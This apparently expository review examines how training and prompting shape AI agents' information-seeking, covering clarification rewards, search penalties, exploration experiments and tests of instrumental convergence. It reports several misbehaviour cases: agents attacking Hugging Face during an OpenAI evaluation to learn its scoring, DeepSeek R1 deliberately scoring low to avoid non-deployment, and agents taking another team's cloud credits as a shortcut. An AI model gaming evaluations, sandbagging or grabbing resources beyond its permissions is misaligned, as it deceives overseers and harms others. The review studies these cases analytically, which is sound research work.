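They also asked 50 people to compare a direct answer, an ordinary question and a curiosity-oriented question as replies to the same message. People most often preferred the direct answer, but more often chose the curiosity-oriented question as the one that would keep them thinking. The researchers counted a question as useful if most raters found that it aroused curiosity, was acceptable to ask and was not a burden. Of 93 curiosity-oriented questions, 18 met this standard, 39 did not, and 36 were ambiguous. Ratings like these provide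 some information that usage records lack, but they come from onlookers who had no task of their own to finish.

In a small test, researchers gave GPT-5-mini 80 messages that they had picked as good occasions for a question. It asked something in 7.5% of its replies when told to answer directly and in 96.2% when told to ask if needed. A company could therefore greatly change how often questions appear in its chatbot's usage records by editing one line of the instructions, without changing the model.

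### What one incident can show

During an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026, agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators from the research organisation METR judged that the agents did this mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored. This makes the attack an example of sustained, effortful information-seeking in service of an assigned task.

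One incident shows that agents can do this, but not how often they do. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched took part, which is a few per cent at most. That isn't the rate to expect in ordinary use. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible to complete as instructed, which gave them an unusual reason to study the scoring. About 95% of those involved used an internal research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". The agents also influenced one another, so their decisions to join were not independent.

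The evidence about motives is also limited. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that learning how the scorer worked was the most common reason the agents gave in their reasoning, but not the only one. The investigators had only a few days to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They also selected transcripts of agents that had been in contact with one another. To estimate how often agents go to such lengths, researchers would need a random sample of all the runs, including those in which the agent gave up or kept to its instructions.

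## What training does to information-seeking

Training experiments can show why an agent asks or searches, which is hidden in records of use because the agent's model, instructions and tasks vary together. Researchers train copies of one model with different rewards and compare how often the copies ask, search or explore. Any difference comes from the reward or from chance, and chance is hard to rule out because researchers often train each copy only once.

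Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores each attempt, and an update makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. In a popular version called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), each attempt is compared with the others at the same task:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

With this method, a model can learn that asking beats guessing only from groups in which some attempts ask and others guess.

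### What a reward for the answer alone teaches

Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no penalty for queries. If it uses information well, a useless query doesn't lower its reward, so the reward gives it no reason to stop searching. If nearly every training question requires a search, the model can do well by searching every time. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), Search-R1's reward depended only on whether its answer matched the correct one. That may help explain why it searched more often than necessary on about half of the MuSiQue questions.

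The same reward can also produce guessing. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, so a guess is right half the time, while asking the user a good question guarantees a right answer. If the model initially asks in only one attempt out of 1,000, a group of five attempts will include a question about 0.5% of the time. In the other groups, the update reinforces whichever guesses happened to be right. Asking also brings no extra reward if the model's questions are too vague to get a useful reply. And if most training tasks already include all the necessary information, even a small penalty for longer conversations can train the model not to ask.

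### Bonuses and penalties for searching

Developers can train a model to search more or to search less. The same survey lists ReZero, which rewards the model for retrying a search, and Pangu DeepDiver, which rewards extra search calls. *RetroAgent* (2026) trains an agent to plan how to synthesise chemicals. The agent earns a reward only for a complete plan, and loses some of it for using too much of its search budget. The paper reports that changing the size of this penalty changes how the agent searches.

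*LexiHorizon* (2026) gives an agent a bonus for searching because its search engine is sensitive to exact keywords, and the agent may need to try several phrasings. A bonus for every search would encourage the agent to search for no reason, so *LexiHorizon* limits the bonus's size and multiplies it by the score for the answer. An agent that gets no credit for its answer therefore gets no bonus.

*SAAS* (2026) penalises only searches that seem unnecessary, and only when the answer is fully correct. If a question doesn't require searching, each search subtracts a fixed amount α. If it does, the penalty for *N* searches is:

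α × max(0, *N* − *N*min)

Here *N*min is the fewest searches in any correct attempt in the group. If three correct attempts used two, three and five searches, their penalties are 0, α and 3α. Like the over-search test in *Search Wisely*, this penalty relies on hindsight. The attempt with two searches may have been lucky, and the agent that made five may have had good reason to keep looking.

### Training with a stated price

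Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put a price on questions in both the reward and the prompt. Their assistant, built on Google's small Gemma 2 9B model, answers questions that may be ambiguous. For example, "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?" could refer to the men's team or the women's. The assistant can answer directly, ask one clarifying question, or answer several interpretations at once. Its reward is:

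R = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the answer)

Accuracy ranges from 0 to 100. Under the net-value rule, asking a question is better than answering directly if it would raise expected accuracy by more than α points.

The model held many conversations with a simulated user under different penalties. For each query and penalty, the researchers found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all interpretations of the query, then trained the model on the best conversations that followed that sequence. They averaged because the best conversation may contain a lucky guess, and training on lucky guesses would teach the model to guess.

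The table shows how often each model asked a question on AmbigQA, a set of trivia questions, many of them ambiguous. The Gemini models had only the prompt.

| Model | Price 0 | Price 2 | Price 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 54.8% | 42.7% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 23.6% | 34.2% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 33.9% | 29.8% | 22.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions as the price of asking rose, whereas an ideal agent would ask fewer. Gemini 3 Flash did ask fewer, but it cut back less than the trained model. The trained model also adjusted sensibly to prices other than the three used in training, so it had learned more than how to respond to those three.

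Training made the model sensitive overall to the penalty for asking questions, but the model often misjudged which questions were worth giving up. When the penalty rose from 0 to 20 on AmbigQA, the model made 45% of the changes that would have been best, and 49% of the changes it made were right. On PACIFIC, which has questions about financial reports, the figures were 62% and 58%.

Training can make a model ask fewer questions even when it doesn't penalise asking. Before training, Gemma asked for clarification about 67% of the time when an AmbigQA question was ambiguous. Berant and colleagues fine-tuned a copy on its own best direct answers, which contained no questions, and this copy asked only about 9% of the time.

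### Scoring a question by what the reply reveals

A reward for the final answer gives little guidance about which question to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, developed a method called CIGAsk that scores each question separately. In one of their examples, a user asks for "the operating loss carryforward amount", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. Training works as follows:

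1. The model reads the request and the table, then chooses whether to ask or answer.
2. If it asks, GPT-4o plays the user. It knows which year the user meant but answers only what the model asked. If the question is vague, it asks the model to be more specific.
3. A frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training, calculates the probability of the correct answer twice, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once with the reply removed.
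4. The question earns credit for the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities:

   IG = log P(correct answer | with reply) − log P(correct answer | without reply)

5. At the end, the model earns a reward for how closely its answer matches the correct one, plus a bonus or penalty for its decision to ask or not.

If the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.8, IG is about 1.39. The researchers multiply this by 0.3, which gives a credit of about 0.42. In their example, the prompted model asked "Could you provide more context?", got no useful information, and gave the wrong amount. The trained model asked which period the user meant and gave the right amount.

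IG only scores questions the model asks, so it can't teach a model that never asks to start. The second reward addresses this using labels that mark each request as ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for not asking. It also loses 0.3 for asking about a clear request, and gets 0 for answering it directly.

All the results below are for Qwen2.5-7B on PACIFIC. The answer score runs from 0 to 1.

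| Method | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0% | 0% | 0.312 |
| Prompt to ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.177 |
| Prompt that lets the model choose | 32.9% | 41.0% | 0.481 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Reinforcement learning, answer reward only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Answer reward and IG | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
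| Answer reward and ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three rewards (CIGAsk) | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

Li and colleagues conclude that prompting leads models to ask about everything or to ask vague questions. But the model asked constantly because its prompt required it to. When it could choose, it asked less than half the time, and more often about clear requests than ambiguous ones.

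CIGAsk's advantage over prompting also comes only partly from its questions. Fine-tuning on examples raised the score from 0.312 to 0.581 without leading the model to ask any questions, presumably because the model learned how to read the tables and phrase its answers. The two rewards for asking raised the score by a substantial 0.112 over the answer reward alone. The table shows that the ambiguity bonus accounted for most of the change in how often the model asked.

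The model also still asked too often. It asked for clarification on 26% of the clear requests, and because only about 16% of PACIFIC requests are ambiguous, roughly three in five of its questions were unnecessary. The same method did much better with Gemma 2 9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of the ambiguous requests and 3.1% of the clear ones.

IG mainly affected the quality of the questions. Without it, a smaller model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) asked about as often, but its answer score after asking fell almost to zero. It had learned to collect the bonus for asking but not to benefit from the reply.

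When the researchers replaced GPT-4o as the simulated user with a small model whose replies were often inconsistent with what the user meant, the agent's ask rate for ambiguous requests fell from 87.3% to 46.2%. An ideal agent would also ask an unreliable user less often, because the replies are less useful. But this agent could learn to ask less without estimating the user's reliability, because asking earned less credit during training when the replies were bad.

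### Rewarding information about the user's goal

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use a similar reward for agents that act through tools. Their agents handle simulated customer requests for a shop and an airline. A separate small model, the clarifier, reads the result of each tool call and decides whether to ask the customer something. Its reward is:

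R = (log P(goal | with question and reply) − log P(goal | without them)) / *L*

The goal is a written description of everything the customer wants, and *L* is its length in tokens. The clarifier earns zero if it doesn't ask a question. An irrelevant exchange tends to lower the goal's estimated probability, which earns less than zero. The clarifier therefore needs no labels to learn when not to ask.

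With the agent Qwen3-8B, the clarifier asked an average of 4.2 questions per task before training and 1.3 after. Qwen3-8B's success rate was 15.4% with no clarifier, 14.9% with the untrained one and 17.8% with the trained one. Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% and added only 0.3 steps per task.

That average gives the 50 airline tasks as much weight as the 115 shop tasks. Counting every task equally reduces the gain from 3.7 points to about 2.6. Asking questions also could not have prevented most failures, at least for Qwen3-8B, which succeeded in only 18% of tasks even when it had the customer's full instructions.

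The two methods differ in which model scores a question. Deng and colleagues use the clarifier itself, which changes during training, and report steady improvement. When Li and colleagues tried this with CIGAsk instead of using a frozen scorer, the ask rate for ambiguous requests fell to 23.3% and the answer score to 0.607. The two studies used different tasks and models, and Li and colleagues ran each version once, so it isn't clear that a frozen scorer is always necessary.

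Both rewards also differ from the value of information because they can give credit for information that would not improve any decision. In the earlier example, the check that is right 60% of the time can't change the choice between settings A and B, so it has no value. But it raises the log-probability of the correct setting by about 0.017 on average, and an information-gain reward gives credit for that increase. This can train a model to seek such information, although both methods restrain this in practice because CIGAsk penalizes unnecessary questions and the clarifier incurs losses from irrelevant ones.

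### Information-seeking that no reward specifies

These results fit the view that information-seeking is a habit that developers train into models. After a few hundred training steps with rewards that specified when to ask, CIGAsk went from never asking to asking about most ambiguous requests. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, which suggests that some of Claude's questions have a similar origin. But these results don't rule out that information-seeking also arises in other ways. A better test is to reward only task success and see whether the model starts to seek information.

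CIGAsk's version with only the answer reward provides a little evidence of this. It went from never asking to asking clarifying questions in response to 8.7% of ambiguous requests and 3.5% of clear ones. However, the reward revived a behaviour that the researchers had already introduced, since the prompt told the model to clarify ambiguous requests and its earlier training examples contained clarifying questions.

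Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) provide a clearer case in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using the button problem that Krishnamurthy and colleagues studied. With ten buttons and 50 presses, Gemma 2 2B tried only about 40% of the buttons, and the 9B and 27B versions tried about 65%. The models soon settled on the best button they had found and stopped trying others.

The researchers then trained the 2B model with reinforcement learning. Its reward was the payout from each button, with a penalty for invalid answers, and they varied the payouts so that it could not memorise a good button. The share of buttons it tried fell at first, but by the end of training it had risen by 12 points. Its payouts also came closer to those from always pressing the best button, so it wasn't just pressing at random. The model tried more buttons because doing so led to higher payouts, even though it received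 no reward for exploration itself. This is a small example of instrumental information-seeking produced by training for task success.

The trained model still explored too little, but two remedies that specified the exploration directly helped. Adding a reward of 1 each time it tried a new button raised the share of buttons it tried from about 50% to 70% and further reduced its losses. Training it on examples from the UCB algorithm worked even better, bringing its performance close to UCB's.

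At least for the largest model, the main obstacle was acting on the right strategy rather than working it out. When Schmied and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B write out the UCB calculation before each press, it identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time and pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried 58% of the time. All these models date from 2024, and the researchers did not test larger ones.

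### Exploring without a goal

*Look Before You Leap* found that Qwen3-4B explored less after being trained with a reward for task success. The researchers placed agents in simulated homes, science laboratories and crafting games and told them to explore, without giving them a task. Before this training, Qwen3-4B discovered 28.5% of the places, objects and possible actions on the researchers' checklist. After reinforcement learning on tasks alone, it discovered 18.8%. In one case, the trained agent looked around a bedroom once and declared that it was done.

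The two results are compatible. In the button problem, exploration leads to higher payouts, so training that rewards payouts also encourages exploration. An agent trained only on tasks has never been rewarded for exploring without one. When it has no task, information has no value by the standard of its training, and it stops exploring. That doesn't show that it would fail to explore when a task required it.

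The researchers therefore added a second kind of training run, in which the agent has no task and its reward is the share of checklist items it discovers. A program builds the checklist from the simulation's internal records, so no person or language model has to judge the exploration. The main experiments use five task runs for every exploration run.

They also developed a procedure called explore-then-act, in which the agent first explores for up to 100 steps without knowing its task. It then writes a summary of what it found, such as where objects are and which actions work, and receives the task along with that summary. The table shows the average success rate across the three environments.

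| Model and training | Task only | Explore, then act |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 68.4% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks and exploration | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploration training helped even when the agent went straight to the task. In failed attempts, Qwen agents used 7.5% of their actions to seek information after this training, compared with 1.0% after training on tasks alone, and they repeated themselves much less. Rewarding agents for exploring without a goal therefore seems to have improved how they pursue one. However, when Qwen3-4B went straight to the task, it improved by 5.9 points in the household simulation but by only 0.3 in the science laboratory. The researchers also chose the five-to-one ratio after comparing several on the household tasks,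 which may slightly inflate the household result.

The separate exploration phase added only 2.2 or 2.3 points and took many steps. In one example, the agent took 49 steps to discover 87% of the checklist for a bedroom, while in another, an agent completed a kitchen task in seven. If 49 steps is typical, the phase uses roughly 2,000 extra steps for each additional success. That is hard to justify for a single task, but an agent with many tasks in the same place could explore once and reuse the summary. A shorter phase isn't necessarily more efficient, because exploring for only ten steps made a second agent worse at the tasks.

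Some newer models explore well without this particular training. Claude Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5% of the items on the checklist, and its summaries raised an untrained Qwen3-4B's success rate by 8.6 points. Anthropic hasn't published enough about Opus 4.5's training for outsiders to tell whether this ability came from rewards for exploring, rewards for completing tasks, or something else.

### Does the training carry over to other settings?

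If training gives a model a general tendency to seek useful information, rather than a narrow habit, the model should also seek it in situations unlike those in training. *From Search to Decision* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how training affects searching and the use of evidence, describes improvements that carried over to new conditions. One method worked with search budgets not used in training, and another improved the queries of different underlying models that shared the same search system. A third, which researchers had trained on a closed collection of documents, also improved results on the open web.

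Other skills were more closely tied to the setting where they were learned. Models that learned to write queries for one search engine became less effective with another. Different engines respond to different wording, so a model can learn to search one system without learning to search in general. The review also identifies two abilities that remain difficult to train: estimating what a search will be worth before making it, and adapting to unfamiliar search results. Both are central to the net-value rule.

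Training to ask questions has also had mixed results. Deng and colleagues trained their clarifier only on shop tasks, yet average success rose by 5.4 percentage points on airline tasks and by 1.4 on new shop tasks. There were only 50 airline tasks, so the gain there amounts to fewer than three more successes per agent. Nearly half of the total gain came from one of the five agents, and an untrained clarifier helped that agent almost as much. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the clarifier learned something that applies beyond shop tasks.

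Li and colleagues say that CIGAsk transfers across datasets, but they retrained the model for two of their three sets of ambiguous questions. Their better evidence comes from two sets of trivia questions that the model had not seen in training. It asked for clarification on only 5.6% of one set and 9.4% of the other, far less often than if it had learned to ask about everything. Some of its questions were apt. When a user asked who had won the Oscar for best director "this month", it asked which year they meant.

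The agents in *Look Before You Leap* also coped better with altered versions of the household tasks, in which the researchers moved objects, closed containers that had been open, and added similar objects as distractions. Success fell less after exploration training than after training on tasks alone, and it fell least when the agent could explore first. Exploring helped here because what the agent remembered from training could be wrong.

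In each of these cases, the agent used the same kind of action as in training. The clarifier asked customers about flights instead of purchases, and the household agent explored rearranged rooms. If training had given a model a general motive to acquire useful knowledge, we would expect one that learned to ask users questions to also become more likely to open an unfamiliar file or run a test. These experiments did not check for this. Li and colleagues leave extending their method to searches and other tools for future work.

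## How to tell a drive for knowledge from a trained habit

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to correct a misspelled button label, and the agent reads all 200 files in the project before changing one word. There are at least five possible explanations:

- Trained habit: training rewarded attempts that began with reading, so the agent now reads first whatever the job.
- Compliance with the prompt: the harness includes an instruction to understand the code before changing it.
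- Instrumental seeking for one task: the same label may appear in other files, and the agent wants to correct every copy.
- A general policy of acquiring knowledge: knowing the project will help with whatever the user asks next, so the agent learns what it can now.
- Intrinsic seeking: the agent places value on knowing how the project works, even if it never uses the knowledge.

The record of commands would look the same in all five cases. The agent's own account may not help either, because the agent could say "I'll look through the project to understand it" in any of them.

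Several explanations can also be true at once. For example, a reward for successful repairs could produce a habit of reading first, because reading prevents mistakes. People have mixed motives too. *Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) sorts their reasons for seeking information into instrumental (it will help them act), hedonic (it will make them feel better) and cognitive ones.

Researchers who investigate misbehaviour in models face the same problem. *Model Incrimination* points out that a worrying action can come from simple confusion, and its method begins by generating rival hypotheses. Gerson and Aditya give an example in *How to design environments for understanding model motives*. Models read a file stating that a score above 50% in arithmetic would prevent their deployment. DeepSeek R1 could score nearly 100% but scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, which looked like self-preservation.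 Its reasoning suggested instead that it thought the user wanted a low score. When the researchers reworded the materials to clarify the user's wishes, it scored that low in only 4% to 7% of runs. One of the new versions also marked the passage about deployment as one for models to ignore, so the clearer wording may not explain the whole drop.

*Stated values, revealed habits* recommends treating models' tendencies as habits, not as preferences or values. That is a sensible starting point for a single observation, but it doesn't settle whether a model has a drive for knowledge, because a habit that adjusted correctly to the stakes, the price of the information and the goal would do everything we expect of such a drive.

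### Five conditions for curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current agents are not curious. They take their definition from reinforcement learning, where researchers have long built curiosity into agents as a reward. Early versions rewarded surprise, but such an agent can get stuck watching static on a television, because it never learns to predict random noise. Later versions rewarded improvement in the agent's predictions. Amayuelas and colleagues derive five conditions from this work:

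1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. These predictions improve during the task because of what the agent observes.
3. The agent chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. The improvement outlasts the context window, the limited amount of text that the model can take in at once.
5. The agent decides for itself what to investigate.

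An agent needs only the first four to be curious about a subject someone else has chosen. The fifth applies to open-ended work, where nobody has set the question.

Amayuelas and colleagues give the example of an agent investigating a new material. If it explores stochastically, it generates a variety of hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its context. If it explores curiously, it keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for the possible experiments, and runs the most informative one. They call current exploration stochastic because the model's weights stay fixed while the agent works, so sampling more varied answers or adding documents to the input changes only its output.

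They base this verdict on systems whose designs can be inspected. Voyager, for example, builds a library of skills, but nothing in its design scores predictions about the environment, so it can't choose actions to improve them. WorldLLM comes much closer because it keeps written hypotheses about its environment, revises them after seeing results, and chooses actions using a reward based on its prediction errors.

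In other agents, any such predictions would be hidden inside the language model. Amayuelas and colleagues concede that curiosity "has not been demonstrated" in these agents, which is different from showing that it is absent. This concession fits poorly with their claim that current agents do not explore curiously. An ordinary coding agent is mostly a language model with a command line, so whatever leads it to open one file instead of another is also hidden inside the model.

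Amayuelas and colleagues also discuss the view that learning from context is enough. A model's predictions can become more accurate as observations accumulate in its input, even though its weights don't change. They grant that this may satisfy the conditions about making and improving predictions. But it doesn't make the agent act in order to learn, and the improvement is lost when the observations drop out of the input. Their framework allows that an agent could avoid this loss by keeping good notes, so the main disagreement is about whether agents ever choose an action because of what it will reveal.

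Amayuelas and colleagues reject the view that agents with tools already have the basis of curiosity because they run commands and respond to the results. They argue that interaction is not enough unless the agent's predictions improve, and they cite Engländer and colleagues' finding that agents ignored solutions they had discovered. But that experiment measured whether agents used a file, not whether their predictions improved. Amayuelas and colleagues also argue that reinforcement learning does not meet the objection that the model stays fixed, because it changes the model's weights between tasks, whereas a curious agent revises its predictions during a task and acts on the revision.

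One proposed way to test whether an agent with hidden workings acts to learn is to offer it actions of similar value for its task and see whether it prefers the more informative one. Claude Opus 4.6 once chose the less informative of two equally short routes on Park and colleagues' grid, but one case proves little. The full test also requires researchers to remove the signal that produces the preference and check that the preference disappears, which is difficult if they can't locate the signal.

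### Does the theory need curiosity?

An agent could fail all five conditions and still seek knowledge because knowledge is useful. The theory of instrumental convergence requires only that information serve the agent's goals. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have no use for an emotion of curiosity. Such an AI could instead estimate the value of information, including facts whose use isn't obvious yet. From past discoveries, it might learn to investigate strange noises every time, and odd patches of soil only when digging is easy. The essay compares adding a pleasant feeling to this policy to taking a pill that makes you love opening car doors. You already open them when you need to, and the pill might distract you from driving.

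The essay makes a good case that curiosity is unnecessary, so its absence would not count against the theory. It doesn't show that any existing agent performs these calculations, and its claim covers only AIs smart enough to do so. It also allows that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people did. That seems quite possible, because training selects for behaviour that works, and a rough liking for new information may be easier to learn than a good estimate of what each fact is worth.

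### What weak exploration implies

Engländer and colleagues conclude that current agents use their environment to fetch information they expect, but not to revise their strategy. This could be evidence against an emerging drive for knowledge. If knowledge helps with almost any goal, an agent pursuing a goal should at least open a promising file it comes across.

One could reply that the theory of instrumental convergence concerns more capable agents. Omohundro wrote about sufficiently advanced systems, and Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, present instrumental convergence as a conditional thesis about capable, goal-directed agents. On this view, we learn little about a later agent with a better memory from one that explores badly because it forgets where it has been.

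This reply is convincing when an agent fails for lack of skill. On Park and colleagues' grid, for example, better record-keeping removed most of two models' exploration errors. But if the reply applied to every failure, nothing could count against the theory. If we call an agent capable only once it seeks knowledge well, the theory is true by definition. Omohundro's proviso that something may explicitly counteract a drive creates a similar problem, because a defender could blame training whenever a drive fails to appear.

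Testing the theory requires a measure of capability that doesn't depend on unprompted information-seeking, such as how well an agent explores when told to. Suppose an agent that does this well has an easy and permitted way to learn something clearly helpful, expects many more tasks, and can remember what it learns. If it still doesn't look, that is weak evidence against the theory. The evidence would be much stronger if several generations of increasingly capable models continued to explore well when told to but poorly otherwise.

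Existing results only partly answer this question. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b did well when told to run the solution file, but usually didn't use it when told only to investigate the files it discovered. It seems more likely to have overlooked or ignored the file than to have been unable to read it. But the agent had no later tasks to prepare for, and it is not among the strongest current models. GPT-6 Astra, which explored unfamiliar games more efficiently than people, would be a better subject. Its success in those games doesn't itself support the theory, because it had to explore to win.

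### What each explanation predicts

Six tests could help separate the five explanations. Five change the agent's situation, and the table shows the results we would expect. The sixth examines the agent's training.

| Explanation | Raise the price | Offer information that can't change the decision | Swap the goal | Make the information useful for later tasks | Remove prompts and tools that invite asking |
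|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained habit | Little change | Still seeks it | Seeks the same things | Little change | Continues |
| Compliance with the prompt | Little change | Seeks it if told to | Follows the same instruction | Little change | Stops |
| Instrumental, for one task | Seeks less | Declines | Seeks what the new goal needs | Little change | Continues where useful |
| General policy | Seeks less | Declines if it has no later use | Seeks widely useful facts under most goals | Seeks more | Continues where useful |
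| Intrinsic | Seeks less | Still seeks it | Seeks the same things | Little change | Continues |

These predictions are simplified, and no single test separates all five explanations. If an agent seeks less information when the price rises, for example, that can be evidence against a fixed habit. But an agent that valued knowledge for its own sake would also buy less at a higher price, just as someone who loves novels buys fewer when they are expensive.

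### Information that can't change the decision

An agent that seeks information only to choose better should not give up anything for information that can't change its choice, such as the result of the check that was right 60% of the time. The test must require the agent to give something up, because even an ideal agent may accept useless information if it loses nothing by doing so.

Before concluding that an agent values knowledge for its own sake, researchers have to check that it can tell when the information it seeks is useless. *When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi et al., 2026) tested this ability with medical scoring systems. One system for estimating stroke risk gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for a previous stroke. Two or more points means high risk. An 80-year-old with heart failure is at high risk whatever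 the other answers are. If a patient has high blood pressure but neither heart failure nor diabetes, and their age and stroke history are unknown, the score could be anywhere from 1 to 4, so the patient may or may not be at high risk.

Watanabe and colleagues showed models pairs of cases, one settled and one unsettled, both with facts missing, and asked them to pick the settled one. Guessing would be wrong half the time. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 34.2% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.5 on 42.5%. At the highest reasoning levels tested, their error rates fell to 1.7% and 12.5%. When the researchers added a relevant fact to the unsettled case that still left it unsettled, Opus 4.5's error rate with reasoning rose from 12.5% to 23.3%. It seems to have treated the amount of relevant information as a sign that the case was settled. An agent with this bias could run useless tests when few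 facts are known, even if it had no drive for knowledge.

The models in that study judged cases but never had to seek information. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) comes closer to the test itself. It adapts a 1988 experiment by Baron and colleagues, in which people chose medical tests that could not change the treatment. The model reads about a decision and a course of action, then rates, in separate versions, its confidence in going ahead and its need for more information. High ratings for both suggest a bias towards unnecessary information. But the model gives up nothing by giving a high rating, and someone can be confident in a plan and still reasonably want to check it. A stronger test would require the model to give something up to get information, and would ensure that no answer could change the best choice.

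Researchers also need to rule out later uses for the information. *Decision Making "Biases" and Support for Assumption-Based Higher-Order Reasoning* (2013) points out that how we interpret a test result depends on assumptions that may change. A result that couldn't change anyone's mind now may matter later when combined with others. The task should therefore end with the decision, and the agent should know this. The task also needs a definite decision. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) notes that the usual theory of information value doesn't directly cover open-ended conversations, where information may be worth pursuing even when there is no definite decision to make.

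An agent that gives something up for information it knows is useless may have a reason other than a love of knowledge. People and animals sometimes prefer to learn an outcome early even when they can't affect it. *Subjective functions* (2025) suggests that pigeons may do this because their expectations are too pessimistic, so the news is better on average than they expected. If so, they are seeking pleasant surprises more than knowledge.

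### Changing the goal

Researchers could test for convergence by keeping the environment the same and varying the final goal. They could give an agent the same 200 files and ask it to correct a label, speed up a page or write a user guide. An agent that seeks information only for its task should read different files for each goal. An agent with a general policy should also learn facts that help with most goals, such as which files it may change and how to undo a mistake. One of the goals should make those facts useless, since an agent that still seeks them may only be following a habit.

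No published experiment seems to have separated a drive for knowledge from a trained habit in language models' information-seeking. The closest, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko's *Instrumental Choices* (2026), tested other behaviour. Ten models worked on seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut, such as taking cloud credits from another team's budget. Two versions of each task permitted the shortcut, but it helped in only one of them. Based on the reported differences, agents took the shortcut in about 8% of runs when it helped and 0.5% when it didn't.

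That is good evidence that usefulness affected what the agents did. But each task had its own shortcut, so the experiment did not test the same behaviour under different goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues acknowledge that usefulness within a task doesn't show that agents with different final goals would converge on the same behaviour. Likewise, the attack on Hugging Face doesn't show what the agents would seek under other goals, because learning how the evaluation was scored mattered to their assigned task.

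A goal swap could also support a rival theory. Alparslan and colleagues describe a philosophical argument for "instrumental divergence", the idea that agents with different goals may pursue different intermediate strategies. If agents sought almost entirely different facts under each goal, that would support divergence, even if every agent was very good at seeking information.

### Information for later tasks

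*Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes the Horizon Task, which psychologists use to vary whether information will be useful later. A player chooses between two slot machines. The first four choices are dictated, so that the player sees either two results from each machine or one from one and three from the other. The player then has either one free choice or six. What the player learns from the first free choice can improve the next five in the long game, but has no use in the short one.

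The first free choice is the one to compare, because the player has seen the same kind of evidence in both games. If players pick the less familiar machine more often in the long game, they are probably doing so to learn about it. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) gave a text version of the task to GPT-3, and *CogBench* (2024) includes it in a set of psychological tests for language models. Researchers have run a small version of this test, but mostly on models too old to be a guide to current agents.

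*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) used other slot-machine problems and found that models without extended thinking explored more at random than people did, and less to learn about the machines. Extended thinking increased this purposeful exploration when the machines stayed the same. When the payouts changed over time, even the thinking models did almost none of it, although rechecking is more useful when old information goes out of date.

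Even a clear result on the Horizon Task would cover only one game with one goal. A general policy should also lead an agent to learn things for later tasks of a different kind. Researchers could tell one group of agents that they will receive five more requests about the same project and keep their notes, and tell another group that their notes will be deleted after the current job. If only the first group read more than the job required, that would be good evidence that they were gathering knowledge for later use. Players in Molinaro and colleagues' potion game didn't know they would be tested later, so GPT-5's failure to learn most recipes doesn't show what it would do if it knew it would need them.

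The opposite approach is to tell a model that it has no future to prepare for. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) used a game in which models weighed points against penalties such as a restriction on their capabilities. If a model avoids that penalty only because it will need the capabilities later, it should stop avoiding it when told that the game is ending. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices still responded to the penalties, and the Claude models chose the penalized option less often, though the prediction was that they would choose it more often. The paper counts GPT-5 as partial support for the instrumental explanation, because the effect of the capability penalty was no longer statistically significant in the final round. However, the estimated effect only shrank from −0.20 to −0.16. The study didn't test information-seeking, but the same design would suit it well.

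### Removing the invitation

If an agent stops asking for information when researchers remove the prompt's warning that details may be missing, it was probably complying with the prompt. If it keeps asking, the other explanations remain. Researchers should also replace a dedicated "ask the user" tool with a general-purpose one, such as a message box, rather than remove it entirely, because the agent still needs some way to get information.

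In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models no task. They told the models they had "free time" and gave them a command line and web access for up to ten turns. GPT-5.4 read astronomy news, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns. More capable models tended to use the tools more (a correlation of 0.65) and cover more topics in a session (0.56).

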